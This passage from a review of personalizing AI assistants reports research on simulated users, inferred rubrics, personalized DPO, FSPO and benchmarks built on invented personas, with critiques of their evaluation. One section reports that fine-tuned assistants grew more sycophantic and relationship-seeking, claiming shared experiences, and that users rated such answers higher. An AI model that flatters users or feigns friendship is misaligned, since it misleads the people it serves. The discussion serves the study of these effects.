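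Training also made the method usable for more people. The untrained 8B model produced a valid rubric for only 49.1 per cent of the Amazon reviewers, compared with 99.3 per cent for PARL-A. On Amazon reviews, the margin also grew with the number of past texts, from −0.7 points with two to 0.2 with five and 2.6 with ten.

For one film reviewer, PARL's criteria included casual language with many contractions, loose run-on sentences, and more interest in entertainment value than in plot analysis. These criteria describe how the reviewer writes, which is useful if the assistant is drafting reviews in their name, but they may not match what the reviewer likes to read. Ruth could write chatty emails that cite no sources and still want her assistant to cite sources. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that "only the individual user ultimately defines their own preferences".

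### The two sources compared on the same people

PRISM-X shows that explicit and behavioral evidence can differ widely. Kirk and colleagues compared which of the four assistants ranked first for each participant under different measures. Ratings and willingness to pay, both explicit measures, agreed on the top assistant 72.3 per cent of the time. The behavioral signals were which assistant the participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one. These signals agreed with the explicit measures only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, while random picks would agree 25 per cent of the time.

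These signals are crude. The researchers had told participants to talk to all four assistants, and people may write more to an assistant because it has misunderstood them. Still, a developer who treated long chats as approval would often train Ruth's assistant in the wrong direction.

Past choices are better evidence of a user's preferences than chat length, but few studies compare them with written statements while keeping the two separate. *P-GenRM* tested participants' constitutions, but the prompts also included past choices, so the test doesn't show how much the written statements contributed.

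The personas that Ryan and colleagues inferred from choices matched the users' own statements only a little more often than they matched strangers' statements. Either the personas missed real preferences or the participants didn't choose according to what they had written, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

In PRISM-X, participants gave an average rating of 59 out of 100 to assistants prompted with a summary of their preferences, and 65 to the assistant trained on their past ratings. This comparison is also confounded, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the participants' ratings and conversations as well as their statements, and the prompted assistants gave shorter answers, which participants tended to like less.

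PRISM already contains the data for a better test. A researcher could write one rubric from each participant's constitution, a second from half of their ratings, and a third from the constitution and those ratings together, then check which rubric best predicts the remaining ratings.

### Letting the user correct the rubric

People are more comfortable with personalization methods that ask for their input. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate six ways of personalizing an assistant for usefulness, comfort and control on a scale from 0 to 100. The two active methods (written instructions and ratings of answers) averaged 74.2, and the four passive ones averaged 52.5.

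That gap makes participants seem more opposed to learning from chats than they were, because the passive methods also included psychological profiling and a camera that tracks facial expressions. Full chat history scored about 64, compared with 76 for written instructions. Participants thought using chat history would be useful (about 71) but were less sure that it would leave them in control (about 58).

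The main advantage of a written statement is that Ruth can read and change it. Its weakness is that she has to think of everything herself, and she may not know that she dislikes, say, answers that open with a definition. A model could infer that from her choices, but it could also infer something wrong without her ever knowing, as it did with the homework chat.

One compromise is for the model to infer the rubric and then show it to the user. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say an advantage of written descriptions is that users can view and modify them, and Qiu and colleagues say that people can audit PARL's criteria, but neither study had users do so. The PRISM-X participants did edit a text, but they had written it themselves.

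If Ruth saw "prefers simple explanations without technical detail" next to the chat it came from, she could delete it in seconds. A criterion such as "gives sources" is harder to check, because she would approve it whether the judge accepted blogs or only official guidance. The developer could show her how the rubric ranks the two tax answers, and she would see the problem at once if the blog answer came first.

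## Training the assistant on simulated verdicts, and what real users made of it

Suppose Ruth has corrected her rubric, and the judge now ranks the tax office's instructions above the blog. Her assistant still writes the same way. To change the answers Ruth sees, the developer can use the judge's verdicts to select among finished answers, to build preference pairs for DPO, or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

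### Three uses of the same scores

Say the assistant writes four answers to one question, and the simulated Ruth scores them 8, 6, 5 and 5 out of 10.

With best-of-n selection, Ruth sees the answer that scored 8. The assistant's weights don't change, so a correction to her rubric takes effect with her next question. But every question requires four answers and four verdicts for as long as she uses the assistant. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't change GPT-4o's weights when they personalized its answers for their volunteers.

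For DPO, the developer turns the scores into pairs. One of the six pairs is a tie and is dropped, which leaves five. The pairs record only which score is higher, so 8 against 5 counts the same as 6 against 5.

Reinforcement learning keeps more of the scores. GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The algorithm makes the words of the first answer more likely and those of the last two less likely, and it limits the size of each update.

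Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when the judge has no real basis for a preference. Suppose it scores four drafts of the wedding toast 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1. The last draft gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the clear winner got in the example above. Unless the developer filters out such groups, a tenth of a point of noise changes the assistant as much as a strong preference does.

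Developers can check the reward before relying on it, but the check may not involve the user. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025) trained a personalized assistant by reinforcement learning and had annotators re-score 300 of the reward model's verdicts, of which they agreed with 87 per cent. The annotators used the reward model's own criteria, such as consistency of style, so the test shows that the model applied those criteria properly but doesn't show that a user would like the result. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) reports a more direct check. Its reward predicts how one user would respond to an item, given that user's history, and the predictions correlated at 0.70 with users' ratings.

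### Personalized DPO

All of these methods work with real choices as well as simulated ones. The PRISM-X assistant that was "personalized by training" learned from participants' own ratings, so its results show what real feedback can achieve without simulation error.

The method, personalized DPO, comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Personalized DPO puts ten extra vectors, called soft tokens, before the prompt. They don't correspond to words, and training adjusts their numbers directly.

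To save data, the model shares components among users, as LoRe and PReF share features. It learns a bank of K components, each of them ten vectors long, and gives each user K weights:

soft tokens for u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

The weighted sum steers the assistant's writing instead of producing a score. Training adjusts the bank, the weights and the language model together. For each comparison, let m(u) be the margin that DPO tries to raise:

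m(u) = β log [π(chosen | x, u) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x, u) / π_ref(rejected | x)]

The loss mixes two versions of it:

loss = −α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))

Here u is the person who made the choice, and u₀ is a generic user with its own soft tokens. When α = 1, the model learns only from the user-specific term, and when α = 0, it learns only shared preferences.

If the margin in Ruth's green-tea comparison is 2 with her soft tokens and −0.5 with the generic ones, the two terms are 0.13 and 0.97, and with α = 0.5 the loss is 0.55. Training on this comparison mainly adjusts the generic version, which still scores the five paragraphs higher. But other people's choices push it back, so it settles near what most people like, and Ruth's own tokens have to encode how her preferences differ.

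Users who weren't in the training data get the generic tokens, so they get no personalization until the developer has collected some ratings from them and fitted weights to those ratings.

### What the PRISM-X participants preferred

The 530 returning participants compared this assistant with the pooled, generic and prompted ones. The table gives Kirk and colleagues' estimates of how ratings and prices differed from those for the generic assistant.

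| Assistant | Chosen as best first answer | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by training | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 306 characters |
| Personalized by prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Training on people's pooled ratings produced most of the gain, and fitting the assistant to the individual added another 1.46 points out of 100. That added gain was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and participants' rankings after the full conversations showed no reliable difference.

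The experiment also can't show that all of the 1.46 points came from knowledge of the person. The two assistants differed in their loss and in the ten extra vectors, as well as in whose tastes they had learned, and nobody tested the personalized assistant with the generic tokens or with another participant's tokens.

Personalization may work better in other settings than it did here. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have suited participants who returned to the same topics after two years, and they call for tests on larger and denser sets of preferences.

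Users liked the assistant less when its prompt included information about them than when it didn't. Kirk and colleagues caution that this may not hold for prompting in general. They used small open models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and simple prompts that they hadn't optimized, and they expect prompting to work better in the strongest models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about products with custom instructions or memory, which mostly personalize through the prompt.

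#### Length, flattery and friendliness

Differences in answer length explain much of the table. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. At that rate, the pooled assistant's 49 extra characters would give it 1.25 times the generic assistant's odds, and the actual figure was 1.31. The prompted assistant's shorter answers would give it 0.82 times the generic assistant's odds, and the actual figure was 0.80. The personalized assistant's odds were 1.46 times the generic assistant's, which is more than its length predicts, and its lead remained significant after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

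Fine-tuning also changed the assistants' manner. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Compared with the generic and prompted assistants, the two fine-tuned ones scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They were slightly less willing to commit to an opinion.

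Even at equal length, participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more sycophancy, relationship-seeking or specificity. An extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more rating points, one of relationship-seeking with 1.11, and one of specificity with 4.88. Multiplying the first two figures by the increases in those traits gives a rough combined estimate of 1.8 rating points, more than personalization added. These are correlations, so the traits may not have caused the higher ratings.

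Real people preferred the flattering answers, and the training made such answers more common. If Ruth also prefers flattery, training on a simulation that predicted her choices perfectly would have the same effect.

### FSPO: trained on invented users, tried on real ones

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, examined whether simulated verdicts can replace the ratings entirely. They used language models to generate more than a million comparisons, trained an assistant on them, and tested it with people.

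The assistant is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In training, its input is up to eight choices made by an invented user, followed by a new prompt. The loss, a relative of DPO's, trains it to favour the answer that this user would choose. After training on many invented users, the assistant should adapt to a new person from a few choices in its prompt, with no further training. In one version, it writes a description of the user before answering.

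For the most general of their three tasks, called Roleplay, Singh and colleagues made the data as follows:

1. Language models wrote 1,500 personas, starting from combinations of age, gender and region.
2. GPT-4o wrote questions, some that anyone might ask and some for people with a particular trait.
3. Several models answered each question from different points of view. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend videos and another a class.
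4. A persona-conditioned judge chose between two answers. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers dropped the pair if the verdict changed.

The personas often had no bearing on the choice between two answers. When that happened, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o pick an answer at random and add a line to the persona that would justify the pick. Judging by the entropy they report, repeated verdicts on the same pair were about as mixed as a 66–34 split before this step and a 97–3 split afterwards.

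This repair works because the users are invented. If a persona doesn't mention humour, the researchers can decide that this person likes funny toasts, and that becomes true. Ruth, however, already has a preference, so a line added to her profile at random would be wrong about half the time.

In the human test, 50 people from Prolific each made choices on nine questions, and these choices went into the assistant's prompt. On 11 other questions, they chose between the assistant's answer and a baseline's. The table compares their verdicts with those of the language model that judged for the invented users. Each row gives the percentage of comparisons won by the assistant named first.

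| Comparison | Invented users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO against the original Llama model | 82.6 | 68.2 |
| FSPO with a written description, against the original | 90.3 | not reported |
| Pooled training against the original | 72.4 | not reported |
| FSPO against a model trained to imitate the answers in the data | not reported | 72.3 |

The lead over an even split shrank from about 33 points to 18 when people did the judging. That is still a clear win, and one of the better results for training on simulated preferences. Singh and colleagues report the 68.2 per cent with a margin of 1.93 points. Even if all 550 verdicts went into that comparison, a 95 per cent margin of error would be about four points, so their figure is probably a standard error.

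It is less clear how much of the win comes from personalization. With invented users, a model given pooled training on the same data beat the original model 72.4 per cent of the time, without knowing anything about the user. Real users never compared FSPO with the pooled model, so FSPO's 68.2 per cent win rate with them could largely reflect a general improvement.

Singh and colleagues also told the original model to write about 250 words, in plain paragraphs, and to offer as many points of view as FSPO did. These controls keep length and layout from deciding the result, a sensible precaution after PRISM-X, but they also mean that FSPO wasn't compared with the model as people would normally use it. The questions covered harmless topics such as travel and podcasts, and Singh and colleagues call the study preliminary.

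#### When the same experiment gives different answers

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a smaller study, ran the same procedure with simulated and real users. An assistant summarized articles for a set audience, such as children watching television. The user edited each summary, and the assistant tried to learn from the edits, either by reading the last five as examples or by keeping a running list of inferred preferences.

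When GPT-4o played the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat an assistant that learned nothing, but they did not improve after that. With 30 real participants, the examples produced no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The running list did produce a significant improvement, but the eight people in that group seemed tired and mostly cut sentences, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method for it.

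The edits also differed in length. For children, GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. An assistant trained on the simulated edits would have learned to write nearly twice as much as people wanted.

The human groups were small, and Gröner and Chiou excluded more than half of the participants who finished, for working too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged. They present the study as a warning about experimental design, not as a general argument against simulation.

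### Simulated users as conversation partners

So far the simulated user has only judged finished text, but it can also write the user's messages, so that the assistant trains on whole conversations. If the assistant gives an unsourced answer, the simulated Ruth can ask where it came from, and the assistant has to recover.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters when training an assistant. They trained copies of one small Qwen assistant with GRPO, changing only the model that played the user. That model had access to the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out from the conversation. Two other language models scored each finished conversation.

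The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original. WildBench is a set of difficult tasks from real WildChat users, and language models checked the responses against a checklist for each task. In the human study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns.

| What played the user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
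|---|---|---|
| A model told to act as a user | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| The same, after a real user's opening message | 59.9 | not tested |
| The same, with a random persona added | 61.3 | not tested |
| A model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

Training the assistant against the role-playing model produced no improvement that people noticed, even though the assistant's score in conversations with that model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who tested the assistant only with that model would have seen a large improvement. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to role-playing models being cooperative and writing tidy messages, while real users are vague and change direction.

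The fine-tuned partner had learned from the users' messages in WildChat. Training with a larger version of it produced an assistant that did better on WildBench, but using a larger role-playing model made no significant difference.

The personas here were short instructions, such as "be impatient", drawn at random for each conversation. Suh and colleagues count them among the methods that improve the assistant. The real opening message helped, but adding a persona made no measurable difference. The version with both won only 51.0 per cent of direct comparisons with the version that had just the message, well within the margin of error.

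None of these partners imitated a particular person. The successful one needed a very large number of chats, and nobody has that many from Ruth. The study supports basing simulated users on real behaviour, but it leaves open whether a few dozen of her messages would be enough to improve on a general model.

#### A partner that knows the right answer

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also had success with people, on a task where the simulated user doesn't have to guess at anyone's taste. They took a detailed description of an image, hid some of the details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The simulated user had the full description and answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovered. If the hidden details were the colour of a car, the time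 of day and the position of a cat, an assistant that recovered two of them scored two thirds.

In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match reference images significantly better than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. Because the participants had a picture to match, they too were answering questions of fact. A similar assistant could learn to ask Ruth whether her toast is for a wedding or an anniversary, but the study doesn't show that it would learn which toast she prefers.

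#### Partners that also report what they think

Suh and colleagues use one model to talk and others to judge. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) have a single simulated user do both. After each answer, it writes a private assessment, made up of a thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5, and then writes its next message. The rating serves directly as the reward.

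WildChat doesn't record what users were thinking, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the assessments in the training data after reading each conversation, including the user's next message. Naous and colleagues then compared the simulated users' ratings with those of people who had worked with an assistant on maths or documents. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40, depending on model size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models only prompted to play the user.

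The trained assistants were not tested with people. On WildBench, scored by another model, the original assistant satisfied 28.8 per cent of the checklist items and the one trained on private ratings satisfied 41.4 per cent. But assistants trained with every other combination of partner and judge satisfied between 39.8 and 41.1 per cent, so the private ratings hardly improved on the alternatives. Their main benefit is that they need no separate judge, which cut the computation by more than half.

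Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, turn the simulated user's private thoughts into feedback for training the assistant. Their simulated user learned partly from ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people reported why they had sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. Suppose the simulated Ruth thinks, "It still hasn't told me where this comes from", but types only "ok, thanks". A third model reads both and writes a note that the answer needed a source. The training then compares the probability of each word in the assistant's answer with and without the note, and most strongly reinforces the words that the note makes more likely. The assistant doesn't see the notes or the thoughts when real people use it.

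Agents trained with this partner averaged 29.5 points across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 in the user's role, and coaching raised the average to 31.1. These scores are averaged over nine other simulated users, and no people took part. Testing with several unfamiliar partners guards against an agent that has merely adapted to one of them, but they could all share the same faults. In a separate test by Phan and colleagues, the same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real users and between 82 and 84 per cent when leading commercial models simulated the users.

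*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trained an assistant to offer help unasked. GPT-4.1 played most of its users, and the paper presents the results as evidence of how the method behaves, not as estimates of the benefit to real people. Thirty-four people also compared personalized responses with ordinary ones, using storyboards of the assistant's behaviour. But someone reading a storyboard isn't being interrupted, and much of what such an assistant has to learn is whether an interruption is welcome.

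## Benchmarks built on invented users

Researchers often test personalized assistants on invented users. Such a benchmark needs users, prompts, answers and an answer key recording which answer each user prefers. Real users create the key by choosing between answers, but researchers need another method to determine what invented users would choose, and the meaning of a high score depends on that method.

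### PERSONA and its answer key

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, let GPT-4 supply most of the key. They built the benchmark in five steps:

1. They drew attributes such as age, income and occupation from the US Census Bureau's survey records of real people. GPT-4 discarded the roughly 8.5 per cent of combinations that made no sense.
2. They added personality scores, values and quirks, and GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts. This gave 1,586 personas. One is a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines who gardens and votes Democrat.
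3. They took 3,868 prompts from PRISM, keeping questions that GPT-4 classed as controversial, and matched them to personas at random.
4. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona. It then read the persona, criticized its own answer from that person's point of view and rewrote it.
5. They entered the rewrite in the key as the answer the persona prefers, and the original as the one it rejects.

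Each persona has 200 pairs, half for training and half for testing, which makes 317,200.

Matching personas with questions at random stops a model from guessing a user's tastes from the subject of the question, as it could in PRISM. But it can also give a persona a question that the persona would never ask. For example, one of the published personas is a ten-year-old described as "too young to have political views".

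Step five is an assumption, and Castricato and colleagues tested it by having GPT-4 play each persona and choose between the two answers. GPT-4 chose the rewrite 96 per cent of the time. This shows that GPT-4 can recognize an answer it has tailored to a description, but not whether a person who fits the description would choose the same answer.

The rewrite instructions may also have made the pairs too easy. For every persona, they stated that the person "prefers short answers" and required the new version to have fewer tokens than the old one, presumably to stop rewrites from winning on length. But if GPT-4 complied, the preferred answer is nearly always shorter, so a reward model could score well by learning to pick the shorter answer and ignoring the persona.

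The benchmark also has a test in which assistants write their own answers. An answer passes if a judge that has read the persona decides it needs no revision to suit that persona. Assistants that knew nothing about the persona passed only about 5 per cent of the time. They did best when they were given the persona and first summarized the parts relevant to the question.

#### People imitating personas

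Castricato and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant read one persona and then, for each of ten questions, chose the answer they thought that person would prefer. The researchers told participants that this person "may or may not actually exist".

According to the paper's text, GPT-4's agreement with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, but a figure caption describes its accuracy as relatively low. Even the agreement reported in the text would show only that GPT-4 and the participants drew similar conclusions from the same persona description. None of the verdicts came from a person the persona described.

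Other projects check their invented users in a similar way. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators rated how well a simulated user's messages matched the profile they were shown. *PersonaEval* (2026), which presents a tool for simulating users of surveys, chatbots and websites, leaves calibration against human data to future work.

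### Where the test is circular

Suppose GPT-4 associates retired people with a preference for simple explanations without references. Given a profile of Ruth, a retired bookkeeper, it simplifies an answer about magnesium and removes the links. When GPT-4 then simulates Ruth's judgment, the same association leads it to choose the rewrite. An assistant that has learned this association from the training pairs gets a high score, and nothing in the test could reveal that the real Ruth wanted the links.

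A circular key can even put the worse of two reward models first. Say that GPT-4 predicts 60 per cent of Ruth's choices correctly, which is plausible given how prompted judges did on PRISM. Reward model A has picked up GPT-4's habits and agrees with the key on 90 per cent of pairs. Reward model B agrees with Ruth on 65 per cent. If their departures from the key and from Ruth are unrelated to GPT-4's mistakes, then

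A agrees with Ruth on 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 58 per cent of pairs

B agrees with the key on 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 53 per cent of pairs

The second product in each line covers the pairs where two errors cancel. A scores 37 points higher than B on the benchmark, but B would serve Ruth better.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a judge inflates an assistant's scores because the judge is related to the model that generated the assistant's training data. An assistant trained on PERSONA's rewrites and judged by GPT-4 is in this position.

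Using a judge from another company should reduce the inflation, but it won't correct an error that both models share. This is a real risk, since Zhang and colleagues found that models' judgments about which facts matter to a user matched one another more closely than they matched people's. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses judges from three labs to label what a simulated user has revealed, and keeps a preference only if at least two of them identify it. This removes errors made by a single judge but not errors the judges share.

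*PowerLens* (2026) takes a different precaution in testing a system that adjusts phone settings to save power. GPT-5.4 wrote the answer key, the settings each invented user would want, from a prompt that didn't mention saving power. Mentioning it would have biased the key towards the system's goal.

### Users made of reward models

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) represents each user as a set of ten weights, one for each of ten existing reward models, rather than as a description. Its dataset contains eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts, written by strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each reward model scored every answer, and the right answer for a user is the one with the highest weighted sum of the ten scores. The same calculation can rate any new answer an assistant writes.

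The answer key is exact because no judge has to interpret a persona, but it doesn't describe any real person. The weights are never negative, so if all ten reward models score a blog-based answer above one that cites the tax office, every possible user will too. This population can't include someone with Ruth's standards unless at least one reward model reflects them.

The weighted users differ from one another more than prompted personas did. Zollo and colleagues had one reward model choose answers on behalf of 500 personas. A single answer won a majority of the personas' votes on close to 90 per cent of prompts, compared with about half for the weighted users. But a reward model, which is trained to give scores, may be poor at playing roles, so a chat model might have produced more varied choices.

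Zollo and colleagues also gave their simulated users the OpinionQA survey questions. They scored how closely the distribution of answers matched that of the US public by subtracting the distance between the two from 1. The result, 0.839, was higher than for any language model in the original OpinionQA study, but it measures the match to a population, not to individuals. If half of all real people want short answers and half want long ones, a simulation that gets every person's preference backwards will still match the population perfectly.

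A method can also do well on these users partly because it assumes the same weighted sum, as LoRe does.

### One model plays the user and another judges

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants in conversation on tasks such as booking a restaurant or choosing a film. Its 1,500 users have the demographic details of real PRISM participants. Claude 3 Sonnet generated everything else about them, including their tastes and summaries of their past dealings with an assistant. For one user, a Canadian man between 35 and 44, the model listed Tom Hanks and Christopher Nolan as favourites.

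Claude 3 Sonnet also plays the user. After the conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads it alongside the full profile and rates the personalization from 1 to 4. An assistant earns a 2 if it uses preferences only when the user states them, a 3 if it applies known preferences unprompted, and a 4 if it anticipates what the user needs. Success means fitting the profile, as rated by the judge, and there is no single right answer.

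In the main test, the assistants received no profile. Seven models averaged between 1.93 and 2.32 on single-domain tasks. A 2 is roughly what to expect from an assistant that knows only what the user has just told it, though Zhao and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement in these scores.

When Claude 3 Sonnet was the assistant, giving it the user's demographics raised its score from 2.13 to 2.16, while the summary of past interactions raised it to 2.59. Zhao and colleagues conclude that assistants should rely more on memory of past interactions than on fixed profiles. However, Claude had written the summaries from the same lists of preferences that the judge reads. The Canadian's summary names the same actors and directors as his list, so the assistant could see the preferences it was being judged against. A real chat history would reveal a user's preferences much less directly.

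Three researchers with experience in personalization rated 100 of the conversations, using the judge's instructions. Their ratings agreed fairly well with one another (a kappa of 0.75) and less well with the judge's (0.52 on average). Like the judge, the researchers were outsiders reading a user's profile. Personalized RewardBench, by contrast, based its criteria on what the real people who asked the questions wanted.

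### What studies leave out

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models, including PERSONA. Only 22 (35 per cent) discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative. In 43 per cent, the target was an undifferentiated "general population", and 60 per cent used interactions unlike those a normal user would have with a model. A typical example is a prompt that opens by stating the user's politics.

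The review covers only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, and many of them were about topics other than personalization. Its standard is also low, because a study can discuss representativeness without achieving it. Even achieving it isn't enough, as PERSONA shows. Its personas closely match US census figures, but the census doesn't record which answers people prefer.

Batzner and colleagues offer a checklist that would reveal such gaps. It includes questions about the task, the population, the evidence behind each persona and how closely the experiment resembles real use.

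### A system that did well until users saw it

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested one system, MyScholarQA, both ways in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. MyScholarQA is a deep-research tool that searches for scientific papers and writes a report with citations. It infers a profile of the user from papers they pick, proposes actions such as adding a section on metrics, and carries out the ones the user approves.

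For the offline test, Balepur and colleagues used computer scientists' published papers as simulated users and paired them with questions from an existing benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, picked personalized actions over generic ones more than 90 per cent of the time. The finished reports did better than those from every competing system on three of five measures. OpenAI's tool carried out more of the requested actions, but that comparison used only ten examples.

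Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the system with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73 per cent of what they rated, confirming the offline result that the system was useful. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common errors. The table gives each error's share of the complaints about the kind of output in which it occurred.

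| Output | Error | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6 |
| Profile | A general claim that is true of only some of the papers | 17.9 |
| Profile | A convention of the whole field, presented as the user's own | 12.8 |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as saying the user does X and not Y | 12.2 |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8 |
| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6 |
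| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0 |
| Report | Wrong format or style | 25.3 |
| Report | Part of an action ignored | 22.8 |

Balepur and colleagues say that their offline measures missed all nine. That may be a little strong, since they had measured whether actions conflicted with the question and whether reports carried out those actions. But those measures did not show what would bother people. For example, an action can be consistent with a question and still narrow the report more than the user wants.

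The researchers next checked whether a better-informed judge could have caught the errors. They gave four language models a definition of each error, six examples and the same material the participants had seen. For every output a participant disliked, the test included two that the same person liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four models was significantly more accurate than that.

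These were off-the-shelf models, and one trained on real ratings might do better. The study also covers only one system and only computer scientists. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a judge can rate personalization favorably but be unable to predict when it will annoy the user.

### When an invented user is enough

There are good practical arguments for invented users, since real answers are slow and expensive to collect. *PowerLens* estimates that a full answer key for one user profile would take about 180 hours, although by its own figures (720 situations at 15 minutes each) that is the total for all five profiles. Zollo and colleagues simulated a database of 10,000 past users with 50 comparisons each. Collecting those comparisons from people would have cost at least half a million dollars at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each.

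Invented users can also be reused to test every new method under the same conditions. Castricato and colleagues make this argument about PRISM, whose participants can't return each time someone wants to test an assistant. To protect privacy, *ProactBench* (2026) uses synthetic personas so that nobody can identify a real user from the published data, and *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) makes a similar case for generating whole user histories.

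Zollo and colleagues don't claim that PersonalLLM's invented users are realistic. They compare the benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that helped researchers improve image recognition even though few people need a program to distinguish 120 breeds of dog. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because ImageNet contains real photographs whose labels anyone can check.

Still, knowing what an invented user likes makes some experiments possible that would be hard to run with people. Zollo and colleagues showed a small Llama model examples of answers that a user liked, and its own answers improved. They then showed it answers that the user had *disliked*, labelled as favourites, and it still did better than with none, probably because stronger models had written all the examples. Part of the apparent gain from personalization therefore came from imitating better writers.

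An invented user is enough to test whether a method can recover preferences the researcher planted, how many comparisons it needs, and how well it handles wrong labels. It is also enough to check whether an assistant respects clear facts about the user. If a profile lists the user as vegetarian and the assistant books a steakhouse, the answer key correctly counts that as an error whether or not the user exists. Developers can rerun these checks after each update to see whether anything has broken.

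Questions about groups fall in between, because errors about individuals can cancel out. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) used simulated users to predict which version of a web feature would do better in real tests. With personas based on behaviour on the same platform, the predictions were right in about 75 per cent of 20 click-rate tests and 80 per cent of 20 subscription tests. With personas based on film reviews, accuracy on subscriptions was only 60 per cent. Basing personas on relevant data about real people seems to matter even for predictions about groups.

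A longer persona may not settle whether Ruth will like her assistant. Harry and Feng (2026) prove in *Personas Are Not People* that, under two assumptions, fixed personas, however detailed, can't reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its circumstances. Ruth's wish for sources also depends on circumstances, since she wants them when she asks about magnesium but not when she asks for a wedding toast.

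Results on invented users also don't carry over consistently to real people. FSPO kept part of its lead when people judged it, but the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing model lost all of its lead.

Castricato and colleagues could have tested their answer key with the same 80 participants. Each participant would have filled in the persona's attributes for themselves, GPT-4 would have rewritten ten answers to suit them, and they would have chosen between each original and its rewrite without knowing which was which. The researchers could then have compared GPT-4's 96 per cent with 800 verdicts from the people described.

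## How often the simulation agrees with the real person

GPT-4 endorsed its own rewrites 96 per cent of the time when simulating PERSONA's invented users. In a 2024 test by Dong and colleagues, it matched only 72.8 per cent of the choices made by real people in PRISM.

A coin toss would score 50 per cent on that test. Even a perfect simulation would score less than 100, because people sometimes record a choice that doesn't reflect what they like.

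### Measuring agreement

Agreement by chance can be well above 50 per cent. Suppose Ruth approves nine answers out of ten, and a judge approves nine out of ten at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ruth and the judge agreed 85 per cent of the time, kappa would be only 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. The correction also made a difference in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), where language-model judges agreed with one another on 78 per cent of comparisons, but a version of kappa for several judges was only 0.39.

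For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

Four assistants make six pairs. If the simulated Ruth swaps the real Ruth's first and second choices and gets the rest right, five pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

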